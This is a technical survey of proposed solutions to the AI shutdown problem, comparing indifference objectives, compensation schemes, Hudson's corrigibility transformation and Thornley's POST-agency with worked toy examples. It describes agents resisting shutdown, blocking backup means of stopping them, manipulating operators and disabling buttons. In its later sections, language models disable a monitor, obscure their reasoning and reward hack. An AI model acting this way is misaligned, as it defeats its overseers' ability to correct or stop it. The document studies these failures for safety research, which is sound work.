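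Soares and colleagues suggest that replacing the conditional with some form of counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem, but they leave the details to later work. In the coin example, this means intervening on the button instead of conditioning on it, which leaves the coin alone and brings the value of the arm back to 5. The wider shutdown problem is still in dispute. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, says that the earlier literature contains no goals that are both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives, and proposes a way to construct them. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the case for expecting catastrophic resistance to shutdown needs more assumptions and evidence than its supporters have given.

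## Shutdown indifference computed by intervention

An agent with the 2015 indifference objective maximises E[U_N | not pressed; a₁]. Replacing the conditioning with an intervention gives

E[U_N | do(not pressed); a₁]

This is what the agent would expect from normal operation if something held the button up, whatever else happened. In the coin example, the arm now pushes on a button that doesn't move, so building the arm is worth 5, the same as watching. If the arm lowers U_N by even 0.1, the agent doesn't build it.

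The lottery ticket stops being attractive for the same reason. Even with the device, buying the ticket is worth only 9.1, compared with 10 for an ordinary day. In the factory, the agent expects 5 whichever days the programmers press the button on, so it gains nothing by persuading them to change the days.

The intervention has to cover the whole objective, though. Suppose the designers keep the 2015 formula and change only the bonus that the agent gets after a press, making it E[U_N | do(not pressed); a₁]. Then

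```
E[U; build the arm] = 0.45 × 10 + 0.55 × 5 = 7.25
E[U; watch]         = 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5    = 5
```

The agent still builds the arm. It gets the full 10 when the button stays up, which now happens only on heads, and a bonus of 5 when the button goes down, which happens mostly on tails.

Covering the whole objective is difficult in practice because a utility function has to score what actually happens, and once someone has pressed the button, nobody can observe what the agent would have achieved with the button kept unpressed. Two early proposals avoid this problem by occasionally carrying out the intervention.

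### Interventions that happen at random

The first is older than the 2015 formula. In *Utility Indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI in a room full of explosives and a person with a finger on the detonator. The AI has a strong incentive to take control of the detonator. Armstrong proposes letting a random event, such as a quantum measurement, determine whether the explosives go off, with detonation very likely, and making the AI indifferent to the result. He groups possible worlds that share a history up to the event. In each group, he shifts the utilities of the worlds with a detonation so that their average utility equals that of the worlds without one. He proves that, before the event, the AI's decisions don't depend on how likely detonation is. He prefers a quantum measurement because its probability stays fixed. If the AI could predict with certainty that the explosives would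 go off, the correction would divide zero by zero.

For a shutdown button, the random event can be a rare failure of the signal. Suppose one press in a million doesn't get through. The agent gets U_N if nobody presses the button or if the signal fails. If the signal gets through, the agent gets U_S plus compensation. The bonus in that compensation is the average U_N over presses whose signal fails.

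In the coin example, the arm leads to a press in 55% of cases (50% tails and 5% heads). The failures are a fair sample of these cases, so the bonus is 0.05 × 10 / 0.55, or about 0.91. The arm is then worth 0.45 × 10 + 0.55 × 0.91 = 5, the same as watching. The designers have used only conditioning here, but the variable they conditioned on has no causes, so intervention would give the same answer.

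All of this depends on the agent having no influence over the failure. If it has some, the improbability drive comes back. The agent makes sure that someone presses the button, and it rigs the signal to get through unless its lottery ticket wins.

Jessica Taylor's version from 2016 uses a three-sided die. With a tiny probability, the die activates a hidden mechanism that holds the button up. With the same tiny probability, it activates one that pushes the button down. Otherwise, it does nothing, and the button moves only if someone presses it. The agent sees the button but not the die, and its utility function is

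U = q × [die holds it up] × U_N + (1 − q) × [die pushes it down] × U_S

where each square bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if not. Nearly always, the die does nothing, and the agent's utility is 0 whatever it does. It behaves well anyway, because it can't tell when it is in one of the rare cases that count. If it sees the button up, the only such case is the one where the die held it up, so it maximises U_N. If it sees the button down, it maximises U_S by the same reasoning.

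Before it sees the button, the agent maximises

q × E[U_N | do(not pressed)] + (1 − q) × E[U_S | do(pressed)]

Carey and Everitt call this causal indifference. It needs no compensation, because the agent can't shift weight between the terms. The agent gathers resources that would be useful whether or not the button is pressed, and puts off important decisions until it has seen which happens.

The same device can work in ordinary settings. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's concert example, a human checks the ID of a random 1% of guests. Under one of their objectives, the robot's reward for serving or refusing drinks depends only on the results of those checks. The robot can't tell at the door which guests the human will check, so it gives wristbands only to people it believes are adults.

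### Bad bets and resistance

Suppose people try to press the button on one day in five. Normally, the button goes down whenever they try. If it didn't, they would try something else, such as cutting the power. Someone offers the agent a bet that costs 1 and pays 20 if people try to press the button and it stays up.

```
Actual world                          After do(not pressed)

try         := yes, 1 day in 5        try         := yes, 1 day in 5
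button      := try                    button      := up
other means := try and button up      other means := try
bet pays    := try and button up      bet pays    := try
```

In the actual world, the last two things almost never happen. After the intervention, both happen on one day in five.

With Taylor's objective and equal weights, the agent values the bet at 0.2 × 20 − 1 = 3 if the die holds the button up and at −1 if the die pushes it down. The average is +1, so the agent accepts. The bet's true value is about −1, and anyone who understands the objective can keep offering it.

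The version with signal failures can lose even more, because the agent plans as if every signal will fail. It can go to a businessperson, promise to get its button pressed, and offer to hand over everything it owns if the signal gets through, in return for ten times as much if the signal fails. The businessperson accepts, the signal gets through, and the agent loses everything.

Resistance is the more dangerous failure. Suppose normal operation is worth 10, or 0 if people cut the power. With the button held up, the agent expects a 20% chance of a power cut, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. It could give up 0.5 to make a power cut impossible, which would raise the expected value to 9.5. If the die pushes the button down, this precaution only wastes 0.5. The average gain is (1.5 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.5, so the agent removes people's backup, even though the button works and they would never have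 needed to cut the power.

The agent could get the same gain by persuading people not to try to press the button, because then there would be no failed attempt to react to. In the actual world, this persuasion prevents real presses. The objective can therefore give the agent a reason to manipulate the people who press the button, even if it gives the agent no reason to touch the button itself.

Both failures occur because the intervention cuts every arrow into the button, which removes the influence of people's intentions along with that of the arm. Conditioning keeps both influences. An agent that conditions on an unpressed button infers that nobody tried to press it, so it values the bet at −1 and has no reason to block other means. Under the attribution test, the choice of counterfactual is responsible for all three problems, but no single choice avoids them all. Intervening on people's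 decision to press would only cut the causal chain at an earlier point, and the agent would then bet that people will see something alarming and decide to do nothing about it.

### Repairs that change the estimate or the default

Armstrong's double indifference addresses a different weakness, which is that compensation depends on the agent's own estimates. An agent that expects a press could change its estimate of normal operation from 10 to 20 and collect a bonus of 20. Double indifference adds a second correction, which replaces the compensation the agent would calculate from its altered estimates with what it expects under its current ones. Armstrong shows that this correction is unnecessary if the agent never expects a change of estimator to move its estimates in a particular direction. The method keeps the random signal failure, so the arm is still worth no more than watching. But the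 agent still plans as if the signal will fail, so the bet and the resistance remain. Armstrong accepts that the agent will bet at any odds against ever having its goals changed.

Armstrong's stratified indifference removes the imagined failure, in which people choose shutdown and nothing happens. He wanted the agent to compare worlds where people choose normal operation with worlds where they choose shutdown and it takes effect. The agent therefore works out what people would choose if it took some default action. It scores each possible situation by that choice, even if its real action would lead people to choose differently.

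In the coin example, suppose watching is the default and shutdown is worth 4. People would leave the button alone in 90% of cases, whichever way the coin lands. Building the arm can't move the tails cases into the other group, so the arm and watching are both worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 4 = 4.9. The bet loses 1 in both groups. Neither group includes cases where people have pressed a dead button, so the agent has no reason to prepare for them.

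The method passes all three tests but has a serious drawback. The agent responds to what people would have done under the default, so it may ignore what they actually do. If the default is to do nothing and nobody would shut down an idle machine, shutdown gets no weight. But people usually want a shutdown button so that they can react to something the agent has done.

### Compensation at the moment of pressing

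A more popular repair keeps the compensation but calculates it from the state of the world when someone presses the button. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) tests this in a simulated car factory. Before the press, the agent gets 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After it, the agent loses 2 for each petrol car. By default, people press the button after six time steps, but the agent can divert some production into lobbying them to press it earlier or later. Without compensation, it lobbies for delay. Holtman adds a one-off reward at the press, equal to the value of continuing from that moment under the old rewards minus the value under the new ones. With this reward, the agent builds petrol cars for six steps and then switches to electric cars, however effective its lobbying would be.

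Holtman also simulated the coin and the arm. The agent could make a bet that either doubled production for one step or reduced it to zero, with an arm that pressed the button if the bet lost. With the 2015 compensation, the agent took the bet at every probability of winning that Holtman tried, from 0.3 to 0.7. With compensation calculated at the press, the arm no longer affected the choice, and the agent refused the bet below 0.5, was indifferent at 0.5 and accepted above. It still built the arm when the odds were good, because the arm required no resources and came with the bet. Holtman suggests making sure that such an arm requires some resources and that the agent can take the same bet without it.

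The agent can also manipulate the calculation of the payment. The payment subtracts what an agent with the new rewards would earn, so it is larger if that hypothetical agent would do badly. In one simulation, the agent built a device that would detect the new reward function and disrupt electric car production, then lobbied for an earlier button press to get the larger payment sooner. The device never disrupted the real factory, because the real agent's reward function was a different piece of code. Holtman calls this virtual self-sabotage and removes it by calculating the payment for a hypothetical agent that physically contains the same code as the real one, so the device has nothing to detect.

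The factory example doesn't test for bad bets or resistance, because nobody in it reacts when the agent ignores a button press. But Holtman proves that, until someone presses the button, the agent acts exactly like one that maximises the old rewards whether or not the button is pressed. Such an agent would expect to carry on after a press, so it would accept a bet that pays if people press the button and production of petrol cars continues. It would also gain by blocking whatever people might try next.

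A reply on an online forum illustrates the same repair with two people in London. Bob is walking to Tower Bridge and earns £1 for each minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice has a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. If she presses it when he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 minutes from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10, so his expected reward stays the same. Bob would gain nothing by pressing the button himself when traffic turns bad, because the payment takes account of the traffic at the time. The writer concludes that this fully solves the narrow problem of switching an agent between two goals without giving it a reason to control the switch.

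Bob also has no motive to resist Alice, but only because the payment depends on travel times and nothing else. In general, the designers must say what "normal operation from this moment" includes. If it includes people who have just pressed a button that didn't work, the agent in the power example expects a bonus of 0 after a press, and can raise the bonus to 9.5 by blocking those people in advance. If it excludes them, the designers have to specify a world in which the same people saw the same things and didn't want to press. This is easy when the payment depends only on travel times, but not for most goals a general-purpose agent would be given.

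### Two subagents with a veto

In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell divide the agent into two subagents. One maximises its utility under do(unpressed), and the other maximises a different utility under do(pressed). The agent acts only if both agree, and otherwise takes a default action. Neither subagent gains from using the arm, because each treats the button's state as fixed. One reader objected that both would support a plan to keep people from pressing the button if the agent won a lottery. That would be true if the subagents conditioned on the button's state, but intervening on the button does not change the chance of winning.

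The veto blocks the bet if the second subagent's utility function counts the stake, because that subagent then values the bet at −1, even though the first values it at +3. But a different bet could pay 20 whenever people's attempts don't match the button's position. With the button held up, this happens on one day in five, so the bet is worth 3. With the button held down, it happens on four days in five, so the bet is worth 15. If both subagents value money, both accept, although in the actual world the bet almost always loses. The veto stops the agent from blocking people's other means only if the second subagent would be worse off if the agent did so.

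A commenter on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* concedes that intervening on the button probably has the usual difficulties of causal decision theory, such as Newcomb's problem. The commenter suggests a logical counterfactual that also changes every simulated copy of the button.

| Objective | Coin and arm | Bet on a failed press | Other means of shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning (2015) | builds the arm | refuses | no motive to block |
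| Random failure, the die, double indifference | no gain from the arm | accepts | motive to block |
| Stratified indifference | no gain from the arm | refuses | no motive, but may ignore a real press |
| Holtman | no gain from the arm | accepts if it pays when the agent carries on | motive to block |
| Alice and Bob | no gain from the arm | refuses | no motive, by the choice of formula |
| Two subagents | no gain from the arm | accepts some versions | motive, subject to a veto |

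### Whether the problem is still open

The forum reply answered an account of workshops where several mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, had failed to find a good solution. Holtman likewise writes that his paper closes the major open points. Carey and Everitt wrote three years later that nobody had yet found an algorithm that makes a system accept correction across all plausible toy examples.

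These claims mostly concern different problems. Compensation at the moment of pressing removes the agent's motive to control when the button is pressed, though people who call the problem open often describe it as if nobody had managed even that. But the requirements in *Corrigibility* also cover successors, and Carey and Everitt add that the operator must be in a position to give the right instruction. Compensation also gives an agent no reason to prepare for shutdown. Bob, for example, wouldn't spend one extra minute on a route that passes near both destinations, because Alice's button will compensate him for any delay. This matters if shutdown is possible only with preparation.

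### What the agent won't pay to keep

Soares and colleagues prove in Theorem 6 that an agent using their formula has no incentive to preserve its shutdown behaviour. Suppose the agent is building a successor, and adding a stop function would lower the value of normal operation from 10 to 9. An agent that plans as if nobody will press the button leaves the function out. Replacing conditioning with the intervention do(not pressed) makes no difference, because the agent still compares 10 with 9.

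Taylor's version does better because it gives weight to a forced press. Suppose shutdown is worth 4 if the successor also stops and 0 if it carries on. With equal weights, the unstoppable successor is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and the stoppable one is worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 4 = 6.5. Carey and Everitt prove a similar general result. For causal indifference, they need to assume only that some obedient policy exists, whereas for conditional indifference they must assume that the agent will still be able to obey after any first action it might choose.

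This protects only what comes after the button. Suppose the cable from the programmers' office to the button is fraying and would cost 0.1 to repair. Taylor's agent considers one case where the button is up and one where it is down, and the cable affects neither, so the agent doesn't repair it. None of the objectives in the table gives the agent a reason to repair the cable.

An indifferent agent may even cut the shutdown button's cable if doing so is convenient. In one of Holtman's simulations, the agent could press the button itself or disable it permanently. It left the button alone if interfering lowered production by 1% for one time step, was indifferent if production stayed the same, and always did one or the other if production rose by 1%. Holtman advises making interference take effort. For example, a remote centre could keep sending signed permission messages, and the agent would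 treat their absence as a button press. To disable this button, the agent would have to steal or crack the signing key.

Holtman argues that the 2015 negative result comes partly from a model in which nothing in the world can change the agent's utility function. When he puts the reward function inside the simulated world, the agent usually protects it, including the compensation. But when a visitor offered extra petrol cars in return for deleting the compensation, the agent refused four and accepted six. A penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function raised the number of cars needed to about 5,000. Holtman warns that a large penalty can also make the agent devote many resources to guarding against unlikely accidents, or give in to anyone who threatens to alter its rewards.

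To keep shutdown workable, Holtman adds another penalty of 10,000 whenever an agent with the new rewards could not achieve a minimum level of success. The agent then gives up one car to protect the equipment it will need after a press, and it builds a stoppable assembly line instead of an equally cheap unstoppable one. But the penalty misses a subagent that makes only petrol engines, because the rewards after a press count whole cars. For such cases, he relies on the expectation that an advanced agent would want to keep control of its subagents anyway, since its own plans might change.

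Both of Carey and Everitt's results also assume that an indifferent agent leaves its operator vigilant, and neither objective gives the agent a reason to keep the operator informed. Even vigilance may not be enough, because an agent can make itself so indispensable that shutting it down would do more harm than letting it continue, and the operator would then be right to leave it running. Carey and Everitt therefore also require that shutting down never leaves the operator worse off than a neutral level. They propose maximising reward subject to obedience, vigilance and this extra condition, but two of the three constraints refer to the operator's true utility function, and designers who could write that function down would have much less need for a shutdown button.

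### Impossibility results

*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems about agents that can make a press of the shutdown button more or less likely. The first shows that, under six conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay up will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers it to go down will try to cause one. The conditions include transitive preferences and thinking at least one step ahead. The second suggests that an agent that discriminates between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The third shows that a patient agent will accept losses now to influence a press later, and that a more patient agent will accept larger losses.

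Compensation avoids the first theorem by removing the preference, but it has to do so in every situation the agent meets. Even that isn't sufficient, because the theorem doesn't cover actions like building the arm, which also change the outcomes that go with a press.

*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* derives a contradiction from two conditions that both sound reasonable. Weak indifference means that if action A has a higher expected utility than B when the button goes down, and also when it stays up, the agent prefers A. Sane betting means that if A and B make a press equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility overall. The original example is about a war between two countries, but the same numbers work for a button. The agent can reassure people or alarm them, and it can bet on either outcome:

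| Action | Utility if no press | Utility if pressed | Chance of no press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm, bet on no press | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Alarm, bet on a press | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Reassure, bet on a press | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Reassure, bet on no press | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Sane betting ranks the second action above the first and the fourth above the third. Weak indifference ranks the third above the second, because the third is better by 0.1 whether or not anyone presses the button, and the first above the fourth for the same reason. These preferences form a cycle, so no agent with consistent preferences can satisfy both conditions. The same construction works for any utility function that doesn't value all outcomes equally.

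Changing the counterfactual doesn't help here, because an agent that considers only cases where nobody presses the button values the first action at 1.0 and the second at −0.1, whether it conditions or intervenes. It therefore makes the worse bet. Under the 2015 formula, the agent would accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if someone does, no matter how likely a press is.

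Designers can still drop one of the conditions, and sane betting may be the better one to drop. A comment on the proof describes an AI designed to raise human intelligence. It can run careful studies with people's cooperation, or it can release a virus that works faster and also makes everyone love the AI. If neither plan carries any risk that someone will press the shutdown button, sane betting requires the AI to release the virus.

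## Scoring actions as if updates had been refused

The objectives in the last section are calculated as if something held the button up, which almost never happens, so there is little evidence about what would follow. Hudson's corrigibility transformation instead relies on an option the agent really has. It lets the agent refuse any update (a shutdown or a change of goal) without penalty. It then scores each action by how well things would go if the agent refused, and adds a small bonus for accepting. *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, Hudson's forum post, compares this to replacing a "Shutdown" button with a "Please Shut Down" button.

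Planning as if nobody will interrupt is an older idea. In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong described safely interruptible agents, which learn the best policy for an uninterrupted world and follow it except when a person takes over. Some learning methods value an action by assuming the agent will make the best choice next, even if it doesn't, so interruptions don't lower their estimates. Hudson objects that this works only because the model excludes the agent's policy and people's requests from the world the agent reasons about. An agent that knew people could interrupt it might still plan to stop them.

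### The transformation line by line

```
Input: the original goal G and a bonus δ > 0

1. Split each action a into a₀ (refuse any update) and a₁ (accept it)
2. Find Q(s, a₀), the long-run reward under G of doing a
   in situation s and refusing
3. Set the new reward:  R(s, a₀) = Q(s, a₀)
                        R(s, a₁) = Q(s, a₀) + δ
4. Pay this reward when the agent selects the action, before it acts
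5. Make the agent maximise this step's reward only
```

Q also assumes that the agent keeps pursuing G afterwards, which normally means refusing later updates too.

Suppose an agent has to reach a target and will probably receive a shutdown signal on the way. It can go directly or detour to disable the signal, and it can accept or refuse updates.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Score after the transformation |
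|---|---|---|
| Direct, refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Direct, accept | 5 | 10 + δ |
| Detour, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Detour, accept | 9 | 9 + δ |

Under the original goal, the agent goes directly and refuses. If the designers banned refusal, the agent would take the detour, which scores 9, because going directly and accepting scores only 5. After the transformation, its best action is to go directly and accept. The detour's only advantage was that it prevented an update, and the new scores don't penalize updates.

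The bonus is the same on both routes, so the direct route scores 1 higher whatever the value of δ. The agent gets the bonus for being willing to accept, even if no request arrives, so it has no reason to cause a request.

If the agent also counted its next score, it would lose about 10 by being shut down, and it would refuse again unless the bonus was larger than that. So it has to look only one step ahead. It can still plan well, because Q already includes the long-run consequences. Since the agent gets its reward before it acts, it can't raise the reward by tampering with the predictions afterwards.

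This method scores actions as if the agent refused the update request, without changing whether the request is sent. In the coin example, the arm would send a request on tails, and an agent that refused it would continue and earn 0. Building the arm is therefore worth 5, the same as watching.

### What the theorem guarantees

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if guaranteeing that it would survive updates never changes which actions are best. This definition covers only updates made through channels the designers choose. Hudson's main theorem is that the transformation makes any "basic" goal corrigible, meaning any goal that places no intrinsic value on which goal the agent has, and that until the first update request, the transformed agent can score as well under the original goal as the original agent would.

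The second part also requires that the same action has the same results whichever goal the agent has. This condition fails if people can tell which goal an agent has and treat the agent differently because of it, although they would probably be more helpful to a corrigible agent. The basic version also assumes that refusing an update is always best under the original goal. If an update might make the agent more capable, the designers can score each action by the better of refusing and accepting the update.

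Hudson also proves that the transformed agent lets people override an action partway through, and that no corrigible goal performs better. But the second result measures performance as if the agent's goal survived every update. The agent will therefore take the previous section's bet that a press will fail. It values the bet at 3, as if it would refuse the update, but then it accepts the update and loses the bet.

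The agent also still has a motive to block other means of shutdown. If people would cut the power after a refusal, the numbers are the same as in the earlier power example, and blocking the cut in advance raises the agent's score from 8 to 9.5, plus the bonus in both cases. The agent therefore protects its power supply, even though it then accepts every request and never needs the protection. Hudson suggests that an agent will have less reason to resist other channels if it expects people to try the designated ones first. That doesn't help here, because the score is calculated as if the agent had already refused.

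Designating the power switch as a channel would help only if the agent could really refuse a power cut. If refusals sometimes fail, the post suggests also conditioning on the refusal having worked. This is safe as long as failures are rare and the agent can't influence them. If it could influence them, it could make its refusals fail whenever its lottery ticket loses.

This scoring also doesn't deter the agent from preventing updates when doing so doesn't lower its score. If the detour were as quick as the direct route, both would score 10 plus the bonus, and the agent might take either. If disabling the signal saved time, the agent would do it. Hudson recommends ensuring that disrupting the update system lowers the agent's score at least slightly. The reduction also has to be larger than the errors in the agent's predictions, since an agent that overestimates the detour's score by 2 will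 take it.

Hudson extends the right of refusal to cover updates to every agent the original agent creates, and to every agent those create. The original agent's actions get the score they would have if it refused all these updates. This removes the main reason to prefer a successor that people can't update. Hudson then adds a penalty, larger than the whole range of possible values, for creating an agent that isn't corrigible in the same way. In the earlier example, a successor with a stop function was worth 9 and one without was worth 10. If all values lie between 0 and 10, a penalty of 11 makes the second worth −1. The designers must know which actions create such agents, but nobody has a general definition of creating an agent. As a short-term approximation, Hudson suggests penalizing any action that trains a neural network on an incorrigible goal.

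### Tests in gridworlds and on language models

Hudson's first experiment puts an agent in a gridworld, a simple world of square tiles, where it earns a reward of 32 for reaching a target. Two tiles on the way each shut it down 90% of the time. Only the first is a designated channel, and a button can disable each of them. The agent should accept shutdown from the first tile and disable only the second.

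With the transformation, the agent accepted shutdown in 57 of 64 training runs (89%), about as often as the tile sends a signal. With ordinary training, or with a small or large reward for shutdown, it accepted in 6% to 9% of runs. Agents that couldn't refuse took the detour that the theory predicts and disabled the designated tile in 62.5% of runs.

The other comparisons are weaker evidence about incentives. Agents given the large shutdown reward of 128, four times the reward for reaching the target, still refused shutdown in 75% of runs, so they hadn't learned to maximise their reward. All the agents had first practised on examples in which they refused. The transformation gives its bonus for every choice to accept, while the shutdown reward comes only after an actual shutdown. Some of the transformation's advantage may therefore come from being easier to learn.

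In the second experiment, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each fruit it picks, ripe or unripe. Picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggers an update, after which only ripe fruit counts toward the agent's objective. Transformed agents accepted 95% to 98% of these updates, depending on the fruit supply, and ordinary agents accepted about 5%. Agents that couldn't refuse updates avoided supervised fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, they picked 0.3 pieces of it on average, compared with 7.8 for ordinary agents. They also picked a third fewer ripe pieces. A large reward for updates worked almost as well as the transformation when fruit was plentiful, but acceptance fell to 74% when fruit was scarce.

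The August 2026 version of the paper also tests three language models on 64 programming problems each. A model can pass the tests only by reward hacking, which here means exploiting the tests instead of solving the problem. The prompt contains an instruction to do so and a warning that a monitor will read the model's reasoning and shut the model down if it detects the plan. In two of the three conditions, the model can disable the monitor.

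| Average over three models | Cannot disable | Can disable | Can disable, transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabling the monitor | – | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Obscuring the reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

These averages combine very different results across models. When the models could disable the monitor, the rates were 100% for GLM-5-Turbo, 87.5% for Kimi-K2.5 and 32.8% for GPT-OSS-120B, which often refused the task. Nearly all the attempts to obscure reasoning came from Kimi-K2.5, whose rate fell from 46.6% to 0.2%. Reward hacking stayed near 90%, as expected, because the transformation changes how an agent treats updates but not its original goal.

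The transformation in this test was only a sentence in the prompt, instructing the model to "act as though you will disable the monitor" but not to actually do so. The fall from 73.4% to 1.0% may therefore show little more than that models follow an instruction not to disable something, and a prompt containing only that instruction would have been a useful comparison. The fall in obscured reasoning is more interesting, because the model was told in all three conditions that obscuring its reasoning could help it avoid detection. But the transformed goal also included an instruction to extend the pretence to its thinking, and left out the other two conditions' instruction not to get caught. The test shows that current models can act on this counterfactual when it is described to them. Hudson proposes to test next what they would learn from training on the transformed reward.

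### Whether the prediction for refusing is causal

Designers can calculate the value of refusing an update in a toy example, but in other settings the agent has to learn it. Hudson adds a second output, called a critic, to the agent's neural network to predict the long-run reward of each action. The critic learns from what followed similar actions in the past, so its estimate for refusing is an average over cases where the agent refused. This average equals the effect of refusing only if the critic's input includes everything that influenced both the refusal and the outcome.

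Suppose the direct route is clear on 80% of days, when it is worth 11, and congested on the other 20%, when it is worth 6. If the agent always refused updates, the route would be worth 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 6 = 10 on average. The detour avoids the congestion and is always worth 9. In the training data, operators who could see the traffic told the agent when to refuse, and they did so on 10% of clear days and 60% of congested days. Therefore only 40% of the days with a refusal were clear, and the direct route's average value on those days was 0.4 × 11 + 0.6 × 6 = 8. A critic whose inputs don't include traffic scores the direct route at 8, so the agent takes the detour and disables the signal. Intervening on the refusal would raise that score to 10 and remove the incentive to disable the signal, so by the attribution test, the incentive comes from conditioning.

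Hudson's design reduces this risk. The critic shares most of its network with the part that chooses actions, so it has the same information. The training process can also sometimes, at random, make the agent refuse an update it chose to accept. Those refusals are interventions, like the rolls of Taylor's die. However, they become rarer as training goes on, and the designers can't stop them entirely without losing the evidence of what refusing does.

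One of Hudson's suggestions for using data more efficiently can bring back the coin problem. If no request arrives, refusing and accepting have the same results, so the critic can also learn about refusing from cases where the agent accepted and no request came. But those cases aren't a fair sample if requests follow bad news. Suppose the agent refuses in 10% of training runs, and that in a single step it builds the arm, the coin lands and the arm sends a request on tails. The critic learns from all the refusals, but from the acceptances only when the coin lands heads:

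(0.05 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.45 × 10) / 0.55 ≈ 9.1

Watching is worth 5, so the agent builds the arm. Learning only from random refusals brings the arm's estimated value back to 5. The bias also disappears if the agent sees how the coin landed before the request arrives, because the critic can then value tails separately. The bias couldn't have appeared in the gridworld experiments, where whether a tile sent a signal was random.

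The critic's predictions also depend on how people react to refusals during training. If people don't react because they know the refusals are part of training, the critic won't predict a power cut, and the agent won't guard against one. This removes a dangerous motive, but it does so by making the critic's prediction wrong outside training.

The agent's decision rule also matters. *Defining corrigible and useful goals* assumes that the agent reasons causally about its own actions. A commenter replies that language models can already choose to follow other decision theories, and that training adjusts a whole policy, which is closer to functional decision theory. Hudson expects training to produce causal reasoning by default, but accepts that there is no robust way to select for it yet.

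### Comparing only outcomes of equal length

Hudson's agent ranks its actions by supposing that it refuses updates. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes an agent that has preferences between two possible futures only if it shuts down after the same number of steps in both. It has no preference between futures of different lengths, so it doesn't rank shutdown against carrying on, and no improvement to either future creates a preference. The proposal therefore escapes the earlier impossibility theorems, which assume that small improvements can break a tie.

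Suppose an agent makes paperclips. It can allow shutdown, or give up one paperclip to make early shutdown less likely.

| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (chance 0.9) | 3 (chance 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (chance 0.1) | 2 (chance 0.9) | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists. Thornley's agent compares 1 with 0 and 3 with 2, and allows shutdown. With some further assumptions, Thornley proves that such an agent never pays to change when it shuts down. A stronger version of the result, which also settles cases where neither action is better at every length, says that the agent maximises

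Σ w(length) × E[U | length; a]

where the designers fix the weights w during training and the agent's actions don't affect them. The agent can have accurate beliefs about its influence over shutdown, but it acts as if it had none.

*Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* reports an attempt to train this into two small language models by fine-tuning them with a reward that falls when a model keeps choosing the same length. The researchers then gave the models new problems where influencing shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score at every length. The average probability of influencing shutdown fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama-3.1-8B. Because the researchers changed the models themselves, these results are better evidence about training than Hudson's prompt is. But the Llama model also became reluctant to influence shutdown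 where doing so was better at every length, so it had partly learned to avoid influencing shutdown regardless of the effect on its score. One of the researchers also concedes, in a reply to a comment on the post, that the method by itself gives no guarantee about subagents.

### The coin problem at equal lengths

The formula has the same form as Arbital's fixed-weight objective, with one term for each length, and the same weakness. In the coin example, suppose pressing the button means early shutdown with nothing earned. The agent builds the arm because every late shutdown then follows heads, which raises the late term from 5 to 10 and leaves the early term at 0.

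Thornley accepts that the agent can manage the news and gives an example in the opposite direction. An agent can build a robot that prevents early shutdown if a coin toss brings good news. The robot leaves the agent's expected earnings given early shutdown at 2, but raises its expected earnings given late shutdown from 2.5 to about 3.33. After the toss, the agent wouldn't pay to resist shutdown, so it can manage the news only by committing itself in advance. Thornley argues that the cost will usually deter it. If the robot costs 1, the two expected earnings, weighted equally, add up to 4.5 without the robot and about 3.33 with it.

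By the same calculation, the agent still builds any robot that costs less than about 0.42. The cost needed to deter it grows with the size of the good news, so the cost of a robot hardly matters for a lottery ticket that pays 1,000,000. Thornley adds that the agent won't accept a higher cost for secrecy, so people will probably notice what it is doing. If the cheapest method happens to be secret, Thornley expects the agent to commit to shutting itself down unless it gets the very best news, and calls this fairly benign. This behavior may be safe, but it is also the improbability drive, and an agent that shuts itself down nearly every day isn't very useful.

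An agent might resist shutdown because it treats having resisted and survived as a sign that it is powerful. Suppose it therefore expects 10 paperclips if it resists and survives, instead of 2. With equal weights, resisting is worth 0 + 10 and allowing shutdown is worth 1 + 3, so it resists. Thornley replies that surviving after barely trying would be even better evidence of power, so the agent will put very little effort into resisting. In one illustration, that effort raises its chance of avoiding early shutdown only from 0.1 to 0.1001.

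### Tiny chances of survival

Hudson objects that Thornley's agent treats a very small chance of persisting through a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed, because the weight the agent gives each possible length doesn't depend on how likely that length is. Thornley's argument depends on these small chances. If an action ruled out some length, the agent would have no preference between that action and the alternative, and might choose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown. Thornley therefore argues that a competent agent never gives any length a probability of zero.

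Suppose people are about to shut the agent down, with one chance in a million that they won't. The agent can finish a job worth 1 now or start a project that will be worth 3 if it keeps running. With equal weights, the job is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 and the project is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the agent starts the project. Thornley points out that the designers can train in a different weight. Any weight on late shutdown below one third would make the agent choose the job here. But no fixed weight is right in every case, because the same weight would make the agent turn down the project on an ordinary day, when it has a 99% chance of carrying on and the project is worth almost three times as much as the job.

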